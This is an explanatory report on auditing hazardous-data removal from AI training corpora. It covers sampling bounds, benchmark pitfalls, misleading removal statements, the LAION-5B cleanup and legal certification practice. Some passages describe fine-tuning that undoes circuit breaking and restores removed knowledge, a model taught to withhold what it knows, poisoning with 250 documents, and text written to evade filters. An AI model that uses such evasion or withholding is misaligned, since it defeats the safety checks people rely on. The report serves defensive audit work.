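Instead of counting missed documents, a developer could test what the finished model can do. This measures the ability that removing the documents was meant to eliminate, but the score depends on much more than the search.

Moonshot's test of Kimi K3.1 Pro illustrates how hard a high score is to interpret. The model's exploit-writing score fell from 90.5% to 81.0%, doubling its failure rate, which could mean that the search missed many security documents or almost none. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so the new model's other improvements evidently mattered far more than removing security documents did.

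Low scores are also ambiguous, because a model may lack the knowledge or may have it but fail to use it. The second can happen because the question is in an unfamiliar format or because later training taught the model to withhold what it knows. O'Brien and colleagues ran several checks that can help distinguish these possibilities.

They trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 99,000 ordinary multiple-choice documents to see whether the filtered one had just lacked practice with multiple-choice questions. Both improved by about two points on the hazardous questions, so the gap of roughly ten points remained. They also wrote 1,000 questions that a model could answer either from memory or with the relevant abstract provided. The filtered models did well with the abstract, so they could understand the subject when given the facts.

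The third check was to fine-tune the models on unrelated Wikipedia text, which had no effect on the filtered models' hazard scores. But it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of hazardous material without removing anything from the training data. Before that fine-tuning, circuit breaking had produced lower multiple-choice scores than filtering, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have concluded that circuit breaking had removed more knowledge.

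Benchmark scores can mislead because some questions can be answered from the options alone. On the full WMDP-Bio benchmark, always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%. Three other models all correctly answered the same 405 of its 1,273 questions when shown only the options. On the full benchmark, the model with the keyword-only filter looked slightly safer than the one with the classifier in the final stage, scoring 39.9% compared with 41.2%, but removing those 405 questions reversed the order.

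A benchmark can also miss the same topics as the search. O'Brien's team drew their keywords from papers in the same collection that was used to write the benchmark's questions, so their filter was likely to remove the knowledge being tested. A low score is good evidence that it removed this knowledge, but weak evidence about hazardous biology that neither the collection nor the questions cover.

Fine-tuning gives the auditor more information, but the auditor has to consider what the model learned from it. A model that recovers an ability after training on unrelated text almost certainly had the knowledge already, while one that recovers it after training on hazardous papers may have learned the material from them. Either way, fine-tuning can restore removed knowledge, so a low score on an open-weight model doesn't show what someone could make it do later. None of the defences that O'Brien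 and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning combined with hazardous text in the prompt.

A capability test would be more useful alongside an estimate of the misses. A developer could train several small models on the filtered corpus, each with a different number of known hazardous documents added back, and see how many it takes to raise the test scores. In the invented corpus, labelling a million documents gave an upper bound of 18,400 misses. That bound would be less worrying if adding back 20,000 hazardous documents didn't raise the scores.

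The label-flipping experiment by Rathi and Radford is a version of this idea. To apply it to a real search, the developer would have to choose added documents that resemble the likely misses, including plain-language accounts and documents in other languages, and decide how to scale the results up to a larger model and corpus. The small models should get the same number of hazardous documents as the large one if learning depends on that number, as it did in the poisoning experiment, but far fewer if learning depends on the documents' share of the corpus. Nobody has established which is right for scientific knowledge.

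## Writing a statement of removal that the evidence supports

After a removal search, a developer may want to tell the public what the search achieved and may ask an auditor to sign the statement. The table ranks six claims from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Can a sampling audit support it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The search ran as described. | Code, settings, logs and document counts for each stage | Largely a matter of records |
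| 2. It catches this share of a named test set. | A known-document test that the developer didn't use to build the search | Only for documents like those in the test |
| 3. At most this many misses remain. | A random sample of the remaining pool | Yes, at a stated confidence and under a stated definition |
| 4. Recall is at least this. | The same sample, plus a lower bound on the hazardous documents removed | Yes, with the same conditions |
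| 5. Nothing hazardous remains. | Error-free labels for the whole pool | No |
| 6. The model lacks the capability. | Tests of the model itself | No |

Even the first claim needs checking. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an Anthropic risk report disclosed in August 2026 that bioweapon classifiers had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The company downgraded a verdict it had published in February. Those classifiers screen conversations, not pretraining data, but a removal search could fail in the same way if a software change made it skip some files. An auditor can compare the document counts before and after each stage, and rerun the frozen search on a few randomly chosen files.

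The third claim doesn't imply the fourth, because when hazardous documents are rare, recall can be poor even if the limit on misses is low. A recall figure should also be reported with the amount of text removed, since a search that removes the entire corpus has perfect recall. Estimates from overlapping searches, such as Chao's, can show that a claimed recall is too high, but they can't confirm that it was achieved.

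No sampling audit can support the fifth claim. If the invented corpus had a single hazardous document left, a random sample would need to include 95% of the remaining pool, about 376 million documents, to have a 95% chance of containing it. The labeller would also have to recognise it, and a labeller with 90% sensitivity would miss it one time in ten even after reading the whole pool.

The sixth claim is about what the model can do, which a sample of documents doesn't measure. A capability test can support a narrower claim, such as that the released model scored no better than chance on a named benchmark, but fine-tuning may reverse that result. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The models became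 worse at predicting viral proteins, but fine-tuning on the removed families restored their performance, using about $80 of computing time for the largest model. This matters because developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights openly, as the UK AI Security Institute notes in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

### A statement for the invented corpus

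Suppose the auditor draws 1 million documents from the remaining pool and 100,000 from the removed set. A language model labels them all, and experts read every document it flags. They confirm 32 hazardous documents from the remaining pool and 810 from the removed set. The auditor could then sign this statement:

| Item | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | At most 22,400 hazardous documents remain, and the search removed at least 57% of all hazardous documents, under the definition and assumptions below. |
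| Definition | Biology in the narrowest tier of the written guidelines, version 3, which the auditor fixed before drawing the samples. Borderline documents count as hazardous. |
| Unit | Documents. Each copy counts separately, and all hazardous documents count equally. |
| Corpus | Version 2.1, with 400 million documents before the search and 396 million after it. |
| Search | Detectors A and B, run side by side. The developer froze all settings before the audit. The search removed 4 million documents. |
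| Sampling | Uniform random samples without replacement: 1,000,000 documents from the remaining pool and 100,000 from the removed set. The auditor fixed both sizes in advance. |
| Labeller | A model from a different family than the detectors. Experts read every flagged document without knowing which set it came from. |
| Labelling errors | The model flagged 90% of known hazardous documents in a separate test. The bounds assume that it flags at least 80% of every kind, and that the experts were right. If the model flags only 40%, the limits become 44,800 misses and 40% recall. |
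| Count | Experts confirmed 32 of 1,032 flags from the remaining pool and 810 of 909 from the removed set. |
| Confidence | 95% for both bounds together, with 2.5% of the permitted error for each sample. |
| Exclusions | Images, fine-tuning data, anything the developer adds later, and what the trained model can do. |
| Auditor | Who chose the auditor, who paid, and whether the developer could have blocked publication. |

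The calculation uses the methods already described. The 32 hazardous documents in the first sample give an exact upper bound of about 17,900 misses, and dividing by 80% raises it to 22,400. The 810 in the second sample give a lower bound of about 30,200 hazardous documents removed. Recall is then at least 30,200 / (30,200 + 22,400), or 57%. The true figures are 14,000 misses and 72% recall, so the bounds on misses and recall both hold.

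The row on labelling errors deserves the most suspicion. If the labeller shared the detectors' blind spots and flagged only 40% of the misses, experts would confirm about 14 hazardous documents from the remaining pool instead of 32. An auditor who still assumed that the labeller flagged 80% would then certify at most 11,600 misses, when the true number was higher. The statement therefore also gives the limits for a much worse labeller.

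### A misleading version of the same audit

A developer could use results from the same audit and an earlier known-document test to write this instead:

> An independent audit found that 99.997% of our training data is free of hazardous biology. Our filters catch 90% of such material. A statistically significant sample of a million documents contained only 32 hazardous ones, all since removed, so the model lacks the knowledge to help anyone build a weapon.

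All the numbers could be accurate.

| Wording | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "independent audit" | It doesn't say who chose and paid the auditor, or which version of the corpus and the search the audit covered. |
| "99.997% … free" | The corpus was already 99.9875% free of hazardous documents before the search. |
| "hazardous biology" | Without a definition, nobody can check the count. |
| "catch 90%" | This comes from a test on 300 known papers, all of kinds that the detectors can handle. |
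| "statistically significant sample" | The phrase replaces a bound. Scaled up to the whole pool, 32 documents in a million is about 12,700, and the certified limit is higher still. |
| "all since removed" | Removing those 32 leaves almost 14,000 others. |
| "so the model lacks the knowledge" | The audit didn't test the model. |

Grossman and Cormack call the phrase "statistically significant sample" a non sequitur and single it out as a sign of bad statistics in legal marketing. A sample has a size and a design, but only a result can be statistically significant.

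### What laboratories have written

Most published statements from laboratories make the first claim but give little of the evidence it needs. The model card for OpenAI's 2025 open-weight model is one of the more specific. It reports filtering for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", as quoted by Fortune, and says that OpenAI reused filters from GPT-4o. But an earlier estimate of a filter's recall can't be assumed to hold for a new corpus, which may contain different kinds of hazardous text.

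Anthropic's wording varies with the type of document. Its 2025 research post by Chen and colleagues states that a classifier "identified and removed potentially harmful information" from the pretraining data. "Removed" describes a result, so a casual reader could take it to mean that all of the harmful information is gone, whereas "filtered for" describes only an activity. The company's system cards are vaguer. The June 2026 card for *Claude Fable 5* mentions filtering in the same general words as the later card for Fable 5.1, without naming biology or any other subject of the filtering. An auditor could not test a statement this general or prove it wrong.

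The length of a report doesn't show how well it documents data removal either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives about one page to data and training, and almost 30 to whether people can monitor the model's reasoning. That may be sensible if the main risks lie elsewhere, but one page leaves little room for a definition of hazardous data, a sampling design and error rates.

Moonshot announced that it had reduced the offensive hacking capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The company's comparison of two versions of the model supports that claim, but it would not support a claim that the security text or the ability was gone.

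### The re-release of LAION-5B

The clearest public example of a removal statement concerns LAION-5B, an index of 5.8 billion links to captioned images. Developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the index contained 1,008 live links to suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM). LAION, the non-profit that had compiled the index, withdrew it. LAION's 2021 filters had missed these links.

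Thiel's report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined several searches. Cryptographic hashes, or digital fingerprints, identified exact copies of known files, while PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash, can also recognise altered copies. Classifiers and searches for similar images added more candidates. The researchers did not view the material, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where possible, according to Stanford's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

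LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, the following August. To make it, LAION compared hashes of the original images and links with 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and the UK's Internet Watch Foundation, and with a list from Thiel. It removed 2,236 matching links, including all 1,008 from the Stanford report. It also removed about 65 million entries with both a suspicious caption and a very high score from a classifier for unsafe images.

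LAION worded its main claim carefully, describing the dataset as "thoroughly cleaned of known links to suspected CSAM" and naming the organisations and the date of their lists, July 2024. 404 Media's *Massive AI dataset back online* reports that LAION's scientific lead, Jenia Jitsev, also limited the claim to links known to the two partners. The claim is about a named test set, so others with access to the same lists could check it. The qualification is easy to lose in retelling. For example, the ABC News headline *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* omits "known".

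LAION overstated its result elsewhere in the announcement by calling 2,236 an upper bound on the links to suspected CSAM in the original dataset. It wrote that this refuted suggestions of many thousands. The number is a reasonable upper bound on live links to material already on the lists, because many of the matched links were probably dead. But it is not a bound on links to images that nobody had reported. Cryptographic matching would also miss a listed image that someone had resized or saved again, because any change to the file changes its hash.

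The overlap between the lists doesn't support the upper bound either. The Canadian, British and Stanford lists produced 1,129, 18 and 1,714 matches. These add up to 2,861, but there were only 2,236 distinct matches, so 625 must be repeats. If the Stanford list were independent of the other two, capture-recapture would give a total of somewhat over 3,100. That estimate isn't reliable, because the Stanford study also used the Canadian centre's data, but it shows that the 2,236 matches are weak evidence of the total.

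An elusion test could in principle have put an upper bound on the number of links missed. To certify that fewer than 2,236 such links remained among 5.5 billion, LAION would have needed to check a random sample of about 7.4 million images and find none. It avoided looking at suspected images because they might be illegal, so an authorised organisation would have had to do the labelling.

### What lawyers certify

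American lawyers routinely sign statements about imperfect searches without certifying that they found everything. Under Rule 26(g)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party or its lawyer certifies that, "after reasonable inquiry" and to the best of their knowledge, the production is not unreasonable given its burden and the needs of the case.

That standard can protect poor searches as well as good ones. Grossman and Cormack argue that announcing 75% recall doesn't show that an inquiry was reasonable, because the figure may come from an unreliable method or cover only part of the process. In their example, keywords with 70% recall feed a classifier with 80% recall, and human reviewers then recognise 75% of the relevant documents that reach them, so overall recall is only 42%. They suggest that courts ask whether anyone has tested the method, what its error rate is and whether the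 party followed the tested procedure. An auditor could ask a developer the same questions.

The Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice has a model agreement for companies that use software to select documents for an investigation. The two sides fill in the recall level, margin of error and confidence level for each case. The company has to report how many documents it collected and how many the software classified each way. Other rules deal with documents that are likely to be missed, before any sampling starts. The company can't use search terms to thin out the collection beforehand. Documents with much foreign-language text need a separate process with native speakers, and those with too little text for the software need manual review.

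For validation, the company draws five random samples from the documents it plans to withhold as irrelevant. The Division chooses one or two and reads them, usually in less than a day. If its review changes the criteria for relevance, the company has to supplement any documents it has already handed over. A developer could use most of this procedure, but a sample that officials can read in a day would be far too small for hazards as rare as those in the invented corpus.

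The agreement states that none of this is legally required and that it sets no precedent. Lewis and colleagues add that the agreement covers only searches that finish training the software before the main review begins. Another model is the 2018 order in the chicken-price case, which set out the search process, validation, disclosure and cooperation between the parties, according to eDiscovery Today's *Validation Protocol in In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2025). *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools* (Grossman, 2021) also provides two protocols that lawyers can adapt to most cases.

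Lawyers also have a reason to take stated numbers seriously. Lewis and colleagues point out that courts have sanctioned parties for missing their stated targets, and cite a 2018 order in a case about airline fares. AI developers seldom publish a figure that anyone could hold them to.

### What the law requires of developers

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require a developer to prove how much hazardous text it removed. The RAISE Act does not take effect until January 1, 2027.

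The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring an estimate of what a search missed. Providers must keep technical documentation that describes how they obtained and selected their data and how they detected unsuitable sources, and the EU's AI Office can ask to see it. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models lists filtering and cleaning training data as an example safety measure for the most capable models. Companies that sign it must describe their safety measures and the limitations of each. A developer can meet these requirements without sampling the remaining pool or estimating recall.

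Developers' own frameworks can be just as loose. One in METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025) lists training data filtering among its safety measures, but says only that independent assessment "may inform decisions".

SB 53, in force in California since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report on new models. It lets them choose their safety measures, but prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer in California therefore doesn't have to claim that it removed hazardous biology from its training data, but an unsupported claim could create legal risk. Keeping the records behind a statement like the one above would help show that the statement was reasonable.

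### Choosing the auditor and seeing the corpus

A developer that hires its own auditor can influence the result without changing any data, for example by commissioning five audits and publishing only the most favorable. This raises the chance of a false certificate, just as redrawing a sample until one is clean does. Registering each audit publicly before it starts would expose the unpublished ones.

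The sample also needs protection from tampering. A developer could publish a cryptographic hash of the frozen corpus, then let the auditor draw the sample with random numbers that neither side controls. If the developer later swapped any documents, the hash would no longer match. The Justice Department's five samples serve a similar purpose, since a company that wanted to tamper with them would have to guess which ones officials would choose.

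Developers usually keep their training corpora secret. According to NVIDIA's page for Kimi K3, an earlier model in Moonshot's series, the source model card doesn't disclose the pretraining datasets or how Moonshot collected them. As a compromise, the auditor could run the labelling inside the developer's systems and take away only the counts, but would still need to confirm that the files are the ones the model trained on.

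Outsiders can test some removal claims without inspecting the training data. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) describes a method in which the auditor scores a document by how well the model predicts its passages. The auditor then compares that score with those of similar documents known to be absent from the training data. An unusually high score suggests that the model trained on the document. The auditor needs access to the probabilities the model gives each token, a suitable comparison set and a few documents whose status is already known.

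This test could expose a false claim that the developer had removed a particular paper. It can't show that the paper is absent, because a model may train on a document and retain too little of it for the test to detect. The auditor also can't test for a document that nobody has found.

### Publishing the finds safely

Publishing a complete list of removed documents makes the hazardous ones easier to find. In the invented corpus, one document in 8,000 is hazardous, compared with one in 111 in the removed set, so someone reading at random from the list would find hazardous documents 72 times as often. Publishing a list of only the documents that experts confirmed as hazardous would be far more dangerous.

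LAION had to help people clean old copies of its index without pointing them to the illegal links, so it let them compare the old version with the new one and delete everything missing from the new one. The 2,236 illegal links are among tens of millions of other deletions. LAION considers this safe, though someone with a good classifier would have far fewer links to search than before. For hazardous biology, an auditor can publish counts by language, format and severity, and show the documents only to vetted reviewers.

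Details of the search are sensitive too. An attacker can learn from a published keyword list which words to avoid. The developer can give the auditor the full list and publish only its hash, so that outsiders can later confirm which version the audit covered.

### New data and deliberate evasion

LAION could limit its claim to one date partly because Re-LAION-5B contained no links that weren't in the original. It also supplied image hashes, so that people downloading the images could reject any that had changed since 2023. Developers of text models keep adding data, often at several stages of training. Claude Fable 5's training mix, for instance, included synthetic data written by other models. Synthetic data from an older model trained on unfiltered text could put hazardous knowledge back into a filtered corpus. Each new source needs its own search and audit, or a listing among the exclusions.

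Someone may also write text to get past the search. A random sample can still include these disguised documents, but there may be very few of them. The poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents, and a random sample of 1 million from the invented pool would miss all 250 more than half the time. If the sample did include one, the labeller would have to recognize it despite the disguise. The statement should name the disguises that any stress test covered and exclude all others from its claim.
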